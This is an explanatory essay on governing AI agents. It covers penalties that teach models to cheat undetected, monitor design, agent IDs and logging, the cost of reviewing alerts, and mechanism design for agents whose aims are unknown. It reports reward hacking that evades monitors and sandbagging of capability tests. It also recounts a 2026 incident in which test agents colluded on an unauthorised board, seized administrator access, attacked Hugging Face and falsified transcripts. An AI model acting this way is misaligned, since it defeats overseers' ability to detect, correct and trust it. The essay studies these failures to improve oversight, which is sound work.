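With the penalty, the monitor finds no cheating after the first round, although the model eventually cheats in most attempts. The penalty reduces the total cheating rate from 78 per cent to about 59 per cent, but it almost doubles undetected cheating, so the developer's clean record is very weak evidence of honest work. Raising the penalty would not help, because the model has already stopped cheating in ways the monitor detects. If the task were impossible, honest work would earn nothing and undetected cheating would become the main behaviour after a single round.

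OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares detecting scheming to judging stock traders from the outside. A trader who breaks the law and hides it well looks as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more effective.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing the cheating a monitor caught led a language model to cheat in a way the monitor missed. The 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and submitted a test with each answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, or by removing a check that it had used each number only once. The monitor caught only the fake tests. Before training on the puzzles, the model faked the test in 2.0 per cent of attempts and removed the check in 1.6 per cent. After training without a penalty, it faked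 the test in most attempts. Training with a penalty eliminated fake tests, but the model then removed the check in about 26 per cent of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

The researchers gave their monitor this blind spot on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how common such gaps are. It does show that a model can learn to exploit a gap that it very rarely exploited at first. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect cheating.

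Replacing agents can have the same effect, but only if the agents differ, because swapping one identical copy for another does not select for any behavior. If the agents run on different instructions or have built up different memories, a company that keeps those with no recorded violations will keep the honest ones and any whose violations it missed.

### Keeping the monitor apart from the reward

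Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people in Washington sometimes ask her why developers don't just punish a model for doing bad things. She called this "a very dangerous way to address these issues". She thinks penalising agents for failing at impossible tasks was a large part of what led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer that then adds penalties for cheating pushes the model both to find cheats and to avoid getting caught. Cotra would rather remove the environments that reward cheating. In the numerical example, a repaired test that no cheat could pass would eliminate both kinds of cheating after one round, without a penalty.

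Cotra also wants developers to watch training closely but to keep their monitoring methods well separated from the methods that generate reward. This matters particularly for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, because a monitor that reads it can reveal a plan to cheat. If the monitor's verdict lowers the reward, training favours reasoning that reveals less. If developers instead delete the attempts in which a monitor finds cheating, training still reinforces whatever cheating remains in the data. She suggests using what the monitor finds to repair the environment, and perhaps restarting training from a point before the problem arose.

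Complete separation is impossible, because a developer that shelves a misbehaving model and tries a different training method is also selecting among models. The next model may still have the problem but not show it. Cotra thinks this selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training, which makes far more selections. She describes her proposals as hypotheses and doesn't expect them to be enough.

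Anthropic reports taking several such steps in 2026. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" that its tasks had never mentioned. In April it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. After the summer's incidents it added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, with modifications to avoid encouraging the model to evade the monitor. Results from the 80-environment test model support this emphasis on repair. In simulations the model attacked systems outside its test environment, and it misbehaved more than the same model had before that training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments,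 so some of those environments stayed in use. Anthropic has also promised to review a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards, and to describe the process in its risk reports.

OpenAI uses penalties in training alongside separate monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. In the same post, OpenAI says it is improving its reward models, which score a model's attempts during training, to "better detect and discourage unsafe behavior". This penalizes unsafe behaviour, but OpenAI does not explain in the post how it will keep the penalty from teaching models to conceal that behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company measures during training how reliably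 monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which might reveal whether the model is learning concealment. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert oversight.

A monitor can also guide training without changing the reward. Ward and colleagues added two sets of artificial neurons to their model. When the monitor flagged an attempt, training updated only the second set, which the researchers removed at the end. Flagged attempts kept their full reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding from the monitor. Cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved rose by about 16 percentage points from its level before training. The researchers have so far tried the method only on small models with simple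 monitors.

### The case for penalties

The danger of penalties depends largely on how monitors fail. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example still misses 40 of the 100 cheating attempts, but at random, so the model cannot learn which kind of cheating is safe. Cheating then earns 0.4 points on average, less than the 0.5 points for honest work, and after five rounds cheating falls from 10 per cent of attempts to about 3.5 per cent. A penalty can therefore be useful even with an imperfect monitor, if the monitor's errors follow no pattern that the model can learn. Ward and colleagues chose a predictable blind spot because they believe that real monitors make systematic errors. A developer could test for such errors by having people check a random sample of the attempts its monitor passed.

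Penalties on deployed agents do not change the model's parameters, so they do not select for concealment unless the company later trains on the records. An agent that expects a penalty may still try to hide a violation. Pierucci and colleagues favour such penalties because a rule without consequences relies on dispositions from training, which an agent may override under pressure. Their sanctions escalate from a warning to a fine and then suspension, and the operator can inspect and change the rules without retraining the model.

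Training without explicit penalties can also make covert behaviour much less frequent. OpenAI taught its o3 model to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Rare but serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Taking away an agent's permissions would at least limit the damage from such failures.

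Arbel and colleagues argue more broadly for sanctioning AI agents directly. Agents make many decisions that no person reviews, so holding their owners liable cannot prevent every harm, but sanctioning the agent itself may deter it. Their argument assumes that the agent's goals are stable enough for a sanction to affect them, though the agent need not be conscious. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* offers some support. It describes simulated markets in which collusion between pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty in their reward increased.

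### When a new name costs nothing

A suspension or a bad record applies to a name, so an agent that can get a new name for free can escape both. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models people who meet repeatedly online and can return under new names. In the model, any newcomer might be a past offender, so all newcomers, including honest ones, must accept worse treatment at first than members with good records. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement supports much more cooperation while names remain free.

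In the earlier example, an agent gains 1 point from a violation and is deterred by a 30 per cent chance of losing 5. If the penalty is suspension and the agent can return under a new name without losing any points, the expected penalty falls to zero. If every newcomer must first work with restricted permissions and loses c points by doing so, an offender loses c instead of 5, and the expected penalty is 0.3c. This deters the violation only if c is more than about 3.3 points.

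An entry cost is wasteful when most agents are newcomers. A company that starts 1,000 agents a day, with an entry cost of 4 points each, would lose 4,000 points a day even if no agent broke a rule. An agent created for a single task might spend its whole existence on probation. A refundable deposit from the operator would be less wasteful, because an honest operator would lose only the use of the money until it was refunded.

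*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that human accountability depends on "identity friction", the difficulty of changing one's body and social relationships. An AI agent might escape a penalty by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" close an indebted business and reopen it under another name. The risk is greatest in open markets. A company that issues every name on its own platform can transfer an agent's record to its replacements, as long as agents cannot create others without registering them. In an open market, the record could follow the operator instead, but this would require a reliable way to link each agent to a person or company.

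### Punishing one copy

Even if agents had permanent names, someone would have to decide what each name should refer to. Copies of a model share parameters but can have different instructions, memories and permissions. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection and works with several other companies' agents. The agents together end up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and some of them no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. The original assistant and its 17 copies might count as 18 agents or as one, and a penalty on the wrong agent does not deter the offender.

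What the company should change depends on what caused the violation. If one copy had faulty instructions or more access than it needed, the company should correct those and need not retrain the model. If the violation came from a disposition that all the copies share, ending one copy's run leaves the disposition in the rest. Retraining is a sensible way to repair a shared fault because it would change every future copy, even though that includes copies of agents that had always complied.

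Copies may also care more about a shared result than about their own success. Suppose 100 copies are working towards a result worth 100 points. A violation by one copy would add 3 points, while suspending that copy would subtract 1. If every copy's choices depend only on the total, even certain suspension will not deter the violation. To deter it, the company would have to deduct more than 3 points from the shared result. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents gave up their remaining chance of success to help what they called the collective, which suggests that this is a practical concern. But most of these agents thought they had little left to lose, and one that had agreed to take part in a risky experiment withdrew to protect its own attempt.

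Arbel and colleagues propose organising groups of agents into A-corps, corporations that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp would hold money and computing power in its own name, and a court could take these away if the A-corp broke the law. A penalty would therefore have a definite target even as individual copies of an agent came and went. The agents running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would eventually run out of resources. However, competition for resources would also favour A-corps that profited from undetected violations.

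## Recording, detecting and reviewing what agents do

A company can suspend or correct an agent copy that broke a rule only if it can identify that copy. It also needs a record of what the copy did, a way to find that record among millions, someone who can judge what happened, and the authority to act. Each of these takes resources, and some information is lost at each step. One example is agent 4127, which opened the file of customer passwords at 14:02.

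### Identifying the agent

If agent 4127 shares a login with 500 other agents, the file server can record only that one of them opened the file. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for every instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one session, with its own user and history. Its ID combines a unique identifier, like a serial number, with facts that might matter to anyone dealing with the instance. These could include its instructions, its past incidents, the results of safety tests on its model, and any instances that it created or that created it. Investigators could use these records of creation to trace each of the home assistant's 17 copies back to the original.

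Ordinary credentials are less specific. A user account distinguishes between users, but not between two agents working for the same user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that OAuth tokens, which let software act on a user's account, cannot link an agent's dealings with different companies or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

An ID also has to be hard to fake. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest countering these threats with existing technology: encrypted connections to prevent alteration, digital signatures to expose invented IDs, and content-labelling standards to tie an ID to an agent's output. But the recipient must still trust whoever wrote the ID. If the company that runs agent 4127 leaves a past incident off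 the agent's record, a valid signature will not reveal the omission.

The links between IDs may be incomplete too. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. IDs also carry a security risk, because an attacker who obtains records of their use can pick out the most valuable agents to target.

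Some of these ideas had been prototyped by mid-2026. *AICID* (2026) describes an early system that gives each AI contributor to scientific research a permanent identifier and a public profile. The minimum record contains the agent's name and type, its model and version, its human operator and its published work. A journal could use this record to find the person responsible for an agent. It would be less useful for identifying a particular instance, such as agent 4127, because it doesn't distinguish between runs of the same agent.

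### Keeping a log

The company's entry for 14:02 might contain the agent's ID, the command it issued, the name of the file and the result. The company that runs the agent can log everything the agent reads and does, including the reasoning it writes, but an outside service the agent uses can log only the requests it receives. If agent 4127 later used the passwords on another company's website, investigators would need both companies' logs to trace its actions.

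Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool use and message between agents would be impractical. A bank willing to pay for this would still lack some of the data, because several companies hold it and do not share it. The industry also has no common format for recording which model ran, what tools it used and what data it read.

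The company could reduce the volume by sampling, as network engineers do when they log one packet in every 1,000. Sampling works well for studying typical behaviour but badly for finding rare violations. If ten of a million actions a day are harmful and the company logs a random one in 1,000, the day's log has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing any of them. Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring according to risk, which suits this problem better. The company could log every access to the password file and only a sample of the actions of agents that summarise meetings.

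It must then decide how long to keep the log. Some harm appears only after the agent responsible has stopped running, and another agent may have continued its work, so Chan, Ezell and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlast the agents they describe. But when agents do much of a person's work, their logs come close to being a record of that person, so some business customers want their supplier to keep none. Google kept logs for 72 hours under one such arrangement. If somebody noticed the stolen passwords a week later, the entry for 14:02 would be gone. A company that keeps logs for longer, by choice or by law, can limit the intrusion by giving most staff only totals and releasing identifiable entries to investigators who show a need for them.

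### From a million actions to a few alerts

A monitor can check actions as they happen without storing them, but it will detect only problems it can identify at that moment. It therefore works best with clear rules, such as one that forbids opening the password file without a repair ticket. Other problems involve many agents. If 300 agents each look up one customer's password, every lookup may seem routine, but a monitor that uses agent IDs to combine their activity could detect the pattern.

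Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor flags 99 per cent of harmful actions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 is correct.

If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, the day's alerts take 168 hours, or the full working day of 21 reviewers. At $60 an hour, this costs about $10,100, or roughly $1,000 for each harmful action found. A detector that caught every harmful action would hardly change these figures, since it would find only one more every ten days. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of its present level.

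The company could instead run a slower, more capable automated check on only the flagged actions. Suppose this check passes 95 per cent of the true alerts and 2 per cent of the false ones to a person.

| | Detector alone | Detector and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions sent to a person each day | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Harmless actions sent to a person each day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1% | 32% |
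| Reviewers' hours each day | 168 | 5 |
| Harmful actions missed in 30 days | 3 | 18 |

At 50 cents an alert, the slower check costs about $500 a day, and the reviewers now cost about $300. Running the same check on all million actions would cost $500,000. Assuming that reviewers make no mistakes, the company saves about $9,300 a day but misses six times as many violations, which amounts to one more every two days. The arrangement therefore saves money overall only if a missed violation does less than about $19,000 of damage on average. The theft of a password file could easily do more than that, so the company might send every alert about the file straight to a person and use the slower check for everything else.

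These figures also hold only if the slower check can correct the detector's mistakes. If both use the same model and the same evidence, the check may repeat those mistakes.

When Anthropic screened its models' outputs for policy violations, it gave all traffic a light check and reserved more intensive analysis for whatever looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen report that this cut the extra computing required from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. Anthropic also filters flagged transcripts from its internal agents automatically, so that only a few reach a person. People can estimate how many real violations the filter missed by checking a random sample of the transcripts it dismissed, as they can with monitors used in training.

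### Reviewing an alert and acting on it

Whoever receives the alert about agent 4127 has to find out whether a repair required the passwords, which takes knowledge of the work as well as of the monitoring system. In the bank example, a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent that turned down a client made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. The volume of alerts makes careful judgement harder. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71 per cent among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. Someone who has just dismissed 99 false alarms is likely to expect the next one to be false too.

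The reviewer's doubts matter less if the company has already decided what to do when nobody is sure. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff who cannot rule out a violation in time should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

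A rule like this is practical only if false alarms are rare. With the detector alone, the company in the example would receive an alert every 86 seconds and have some activity paused almost all the time. With the slower check, alerts would arrive about every 49 minutes. OpenAI limits the burden by paging staff only for the most severe cases. Pausing the right agent may also not be enough. If agent 4127 has passed the passwords to agents it created, the company has to find and stop those as well.

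### Better monitoring or fewer agents

A company can buy better detectors or pay agents to report one another, but it can also reduce its monitoring burden by running fewer agents. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) examines when this is worthwhile. In its model, a principal chooses the number of identical agents, n, and the reward for their work. Each agent chooses an amount of effort, e, at a cost of ½ce², so each extra unit of effort costs it more than the last. The principal cannot see effort, only a measure of the team's total output that includes random error with variance G(n)σ². Here σ² is how unreliable the measurement is, and G(n) grows faster than the team does, so the error variance for 20 agents is more than twice that for ten.

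Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus, b, for every unit of measured output. A larger bonus produces more effort, since each agent chooses e = b/c, but it also exposes the agent to more random variation in its reward. Ray assumes that agents dislike such variation, to a degree r, and that the principal must compensate them for it. If a unit of output is worth q, the best bonus for a team of a given size is

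b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²).

When measurement gets worse, a principal with a fixed team should therefore offer a smaller bonus. But a principal that can also change the team's size should shrink it, which makes the remaining agents easier to measure. Ray proves that if G(n) is a power of n, such as n², the smaller team exactly offsets the worse measurement, so the best bonus does not change.

For example, let G(n) be n² and rcσ² be 0.0001. The best team has 100 agents, with a bonus of half the value of each unit of output. If the error variance then quadruples, a principal that keeps all 100 agents should cut the bonus to a fifth of the value of each unit. It would earn 25 per cent more by cutting the team to 50 and leaving the bonus at half.

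Ray then adds an AI supervisor that can reduce the measurement error by devoting resources to monitoring. The principal cannot see how much the supervisor devotes, so it ties the supervisor's reward to the team's measured output. The supervisor monitors because more accurate measurement makes its own reward steadier. Its monitoring also makes the workers' rewards steadier. Ray finds that adjusting the team remains the better response, and that pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient.

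All of this depends on agents disliking uncertain rewards. If they don't (r is zero), measurement error gives the principal no reason to limit the team, and the supervisor does no monitoring at all. Ray defends the assumption by arguing that very low payoffs could exhaust an agent's budget and force it to shut down. That is plausible for an agent that pays for its own computing power, but less so for one whose only reward is a score in training. The model also covers how much agents contribute, not whether they do harm, and Ray has not tested it on real agents. His practical advice may still apply to the earlier example, simply because a company that halves the number of actions also halves its false alarms.

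### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how these steps can fail even when there are plenty of records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 joined the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

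OpenAI's own report describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, and more warnings followed.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to the test and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
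| 5 July | An internal service failed and triggered an alert | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control and took the service offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and on 20 July linked their agents to the attack |

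OpenAI recognised its part in the attack a week after the breach. Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes detecting and analysing the intrusion largely with the company's own AI. When OpenAI replayed the activity, its newer monitors raised an early alert, but that test had the benefit of hindsight, and an alert does not guarantee the right decision. Responders had found the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still had not recognised its significance in early July.

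Both companies had extensive records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a passage in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their written reasoning. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If all 1,300 averaged only 2 million tokens, one person working full time would need about 65 years to read them.

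The investigators were two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the two initially planned. They interviewed nine researchers, worked out who had coordinated whom, and estimated the times of actions that were undated in the transcripts. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents read the material. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders, and from this estimated that they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

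Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI failed to preserve the other 10 per cent. The investigators attribute the gaps partly to resets of the agents' working environments, and some transcripts appeared to end early. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the surviving transcripts. The falsified entries they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Until someone reconciles these accounts, operators should be cautious about assuming that agents cannot forge transcripts.

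The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what happened after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators stated that it had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. Kahn quotes a policy expert who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer set such limits on a crash investigation. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but the investigators also credited OpenAI with giving them unusually open access to unredacted transcripts.

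### Recorded, read and understood

A company can store a record that nobody reads. Even someone who reads it may not understand it, meaning they can't explain what happened well enough to choose the right response. A detector may read agent 4127's entry a second after the server stores it, but understanding the entry requires finding out whether there was a repair to do, who authorised it and where the passwords went next.

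AI systems have reduced the work of reading transcripts much more than the work of understanding them. Wijk and colleagues used agents that produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out having been misled. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outside report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. Readers of either report depend on many earlier decisions about what to include.

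The two reports differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, since many of them already had the answers. Hiding the answers more securely would address the motive OpenAI describes, but would do little about agents that already have them. OpenAI now treats models' written reasoning as useful evidence of misbehaviour, although its monitors examine it together with the models' actions.

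Deterrence depends on the share of violations that are recorded, flagged and correctly reviewed. Suppose a company records 98 per cent of violations, its monitors flag 94 per cent of those, and reviewers correctly understand and act on 20 per cent of the flagged cases. The detection probability is then about 18 per cent, which is too low to deter the coding agent in the earlier example, whose break-even point was 20 per cent. Perfect recording would raise the probability by less than half a percentage point. If reviewers correctly understood and acted on 30 per cent of the flagged cases, it would rise to almost 28 per cent and the agent would do better to comply. The company can estimate these rates by planting harmless test violations and counting how many lead to the right response.

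## Designing rules when an agent's aims and abilities are unknown

Even a complete record of an agent's actions doesn't show what it would do with wider permissions, or what abilities it has never used. A company has to choose permissions and rewards without knowing either. Bergemann and colleagues address this problem with a mathematical model published in September 2026. In the model, the designer doesn't know the agent's type and looks for rules that work for every type it might be.

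### What the agent knows and when it acts

An agent's type in this model has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences, its initial beliefs about the task, and how much it will learn once it starts. The preferences are the agent's alignment, and the actions and information are its capability. For a coding agent, the type would cover whether it can rewrite a large program, whether it prefers quick fixes to sound ones, how common it expects large bugs to be, and how well it can tell a large bug from a small one after reading the code.

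The designer first commits to a set of rules. The agent, which knows its own type, then makes a report about it. The rules map this report to a recommended plan, such as patching the bug if it is small and rewriting the code if it is large. After receiving the plan, the agent starts work and learns more about the task. It chooses an action, which may not be the recommended one, and receives a reward that can depend on the report, the action and anything the designer can observe about the task. The designer forbids an action by setting its reward to minus infinity.

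An agent's report of its aims or abilities can be a statement, a score in a safety test, a plan submitted for approval or its record during a trial period. A capable agent that scores badly on purpose has therefore made a false report. Selection in training can produce the same pattern even if the agent doesn't understand the rules or plan ahead.

False reports about ability are mostly understatements, because an agent can fail a test it could have passed but can't pass one that is beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that models can hide abilities even from researchers who try to draw them out with further training, although adding a little random noise to a model has exposed some hidden abilities. This asymmetry also depends on the test being sound. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had found a shortcut to the right answer for any task, and a test that allowed such a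 shortcut would make a weak agent look able.

### Why honesty and obedience have to go together

A designer could ask an agent for reports in many ways, such as interviews, repeated tests or menus of contracts. By the revelation principle, she can ignore nearly all of them, because she can achieve any outcome that some procedure achieves by using a simple one in which the agent reports its type honestly, receives a recommendation and follows it.

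To prove the revelation principle, we start with any complicated procedure and work out how each type of agent would behave under it. We then replace it with a rule that asks for the agent's type and recommends whatever that type would have done. Lying under the new rule has the same effect as copying another type's behaviour under the old one. The agent had no reason to do that before, so it has no reason to lie now. If no honest procedure gives the result the designer wants, no cleverer procedure will either, though this doesn't mean that real agents will be honest.

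Her rules must still deter double deviations, such as that of the coding agent that called a small bug large and then only patched it. For example, a company gives full network access to agents that score low in a hacking test and restricted access to those that score high. A skilled agent earns 5 points from its assigned work in either case, and could earn 4 more by breaking into another system, which is only possible with full access. If it takes the test honestly, it can't break in and earns 5. If it deliberately scores low but then does only its assigned work, it still earns 5. If it deliberately scores low and then breaks in, it earns 9. A company that checked only whether an agent could gain from lying alone or from disobeying alone would find no problem with these rules.

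### What rewards can and cannot enforce

Some policies are impossible to enforce with rewards of any size. For example, a company may want a coding agent to patch small bugs and rewrite the code for large ones, but the agent would gain 2 points by rewriting the code for a small bug and 3 points by patching a large one. The company can see which action the agent took but not how large the bug was. To make the agent rewrite the code for large bugs, the company must reward a rewrite with at least 3 points more than a patch. The agent then gains at least 5 points by rewriting the code for a small bug. If the company raises the reward for patches enough to prevent this, the agent will patch large bugs too.

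Bergemann and colleagues generalize this into a test for obedience. Any set of situations can be arranged in a loop, with the agent taking in each situation the action meant for the next. For the policy to pass, the agent's total gain from this shift, before rewards, must be zero or less in every such loop. In the example the total is 5 points, so the policy fails. Rewards attached to actions can't change the total, because the agent gives up each action once and takes it once elsewhere in the loop.

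Their condition for honesty applies the same test to types. Each type in the loop pretends to be the next, takes the best action then open to it, and compares the result with what it would get by being honest. The gains around the loop must again total zero or less. For example, if agent A would gain 2 points by doing agent B's job and B would gain 1 point by doing A's, the gains total 3 and the condition fails. Keeping A in its job requires the bonus for A's job to be at least 2 points larger than the bonus for B's, but keeping B in its job requires the bonus for B's job to be at least 1 point larger than the bonus for A's, so no pair of bonuses can do both.

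But this loop exists only if each agent can successfully imitate the other. If B can't pass the test for A's job, a 2-point bonus for A is enough. Hidden ability is therefore easier to handle than hidden preferences, provided the designer can reward agents for showing what they can do. A computer can quickly check whether a given policy meets both conditions, though finding the best policy is harder.

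### Limiting what the agent may do

Permissions are a cruder tool than rewards, but they are often the only tool a user has. Bergemann and colleagues study them in a simple setting. The right action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on a repair. The agent learns this number, but the company doesn't. The agent's bias is the fixed amount by which it aims too high, and the company's loss is the square of the error. What follows is an illustration, not a measurement of any real agent.

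Suppose the bias is 0.2. With no limit, the agent always overshoots by 0.2, so the expected squared error is 0.04. If the company forbids any action above 0.8, the agent still overshoots by 0.2 when the right action is below 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected squared error. When the right action is above 0.6, the agent chooses 0.8, and its error ranges from 0.2 too high to 0.2 too low. These cases occur 40 per cent of the time and have an average squared error of about 0.0133, so they contribute about 0.0053. The expected squared error therefore falls to about 0.029.

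| Highest permitted action | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.040 |
| 1.0 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Always 0.5, no discretion | 0.083 |

A tighter cap prevents more overshooting but also stops the agent from acting on what it knows when the right action is high. The best cap is 1 minus the bias until the bias reaches 0.5. For any larger bias, the best cap stays at 0.5, which the agent always hits, so the company might as well set the action itself.

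Even the unrestricted agent does better than a fixed action here, because the benefit of its knowledge outweighs the harm from its bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Delegating one kind of problem can be rational despite moderate misalignment if the AI system has enough knowledge or abilities that the principal lacks, but delegating every problem requires almost perfect alignment.

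A principal can also limit what an agent learns. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI system that advises on a treatment that helps 40 per cent of patients. Each treatment scores 1 point if the patient needs it and −1 if not. The designer gives the system a further fact that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the gain is 0.4 points per patient. At worst, a misaligned system claims that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do, and treating that whole group loses 0.6 points per patient. The false claim fits the known 40 per cent rate, so comparing it with past data won't expose it.

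The designer can limit this damage by giving the system facts that identify only small groups. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the system can distinguish only a group of 1 per cent, it can cause needless treatment for at most that 1 per cent, but it can also help at most 1 per cent. The designer can't avoid this trade-off in Fudenberg and Liang's analysis, because they must decide what to tell the system without knowing whether it is aligned. An operator deciding whether to withhold customer records from an agent faces the same trade-off.

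### Agents that underperform in tests

Developers already base permissions on test results. Bergemann and colleagues quote published policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards before the release of models with more dangerous abilities. Such a policy may give an agent that wants wide access a reason to sandbag, or hide what it can do. Models have done this in experiments when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of the ability. Rauba and colleagues classify sandbagging as hidden information, treating the model's release as equivalent to the signing of a contract.

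Whether an agent gains from sandbagging depends on how bias changes with ability. To extend the illustration, suppose a company has an agent that is equally likely to be the weaker or the more capable of two types. One type has a bias of 0.1 and a best cap of 0.9, and the other has a bias of 0.3 and a best cap of 0.7. Both types prefer a looser cap. The company knows which bias goes with which ability level, but not which type of agent it has.

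If the more capable agent has the smaller bias, the company can offer a cap of 0.9 for a high score on an ability test and 0.7 for a low one. The more capable agent shows its full ability because it wants the looser cap. The weaker agent wants the looser cap too, but it can't score high enough to get it. The company does as well as if it had known the agent's bias and ability from the start.

If the abler agent has the larger bias, the company would instead like to give high scorers the tighter cap. But the abler agent then fails the test on purpose and gets the looser cap of 0.9. Any scheme that gives low scorers a looser cap has this flaw, so the best the company can do is give both agents the same cap, about 0.78, whatever they score.

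| Expected squared error | Abler agent less biased | Abler agent more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Company knows which agent it has | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| Test decides between caps of 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.0313 | 0.0360 |
| Same cap of 0.78 for both | 0.0332 | 0.0332 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove the same results for a continuous range of abilities. They also consider the case where bias rises with ability and then falls. The best rules then place agents in a middle range of ability under a common cap and give more freedom to the most able agents, whose scores prove that they are past the dangerous range.

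The favourable case depends on the company knowing how agents' ability relates to their bias, since only then can it use a test of ability to sort them by bias. Nobody has established that relation for real models. If the company wrongly believes that abler agents are less biased, it will give the loosest limits to the agents that most need tight ones.

### Better behaviour or better knowledge of it

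A developer can make agents less biased on average, or it can become more certain about how biased they are. Bergemann and colleagues use the term interpretability for this certainty, so it means a narrow spread in the designer's beliefs about the bias. (Most AI researchers use the word for the study of a model's internal workings, which is one way to narrow the spread.)

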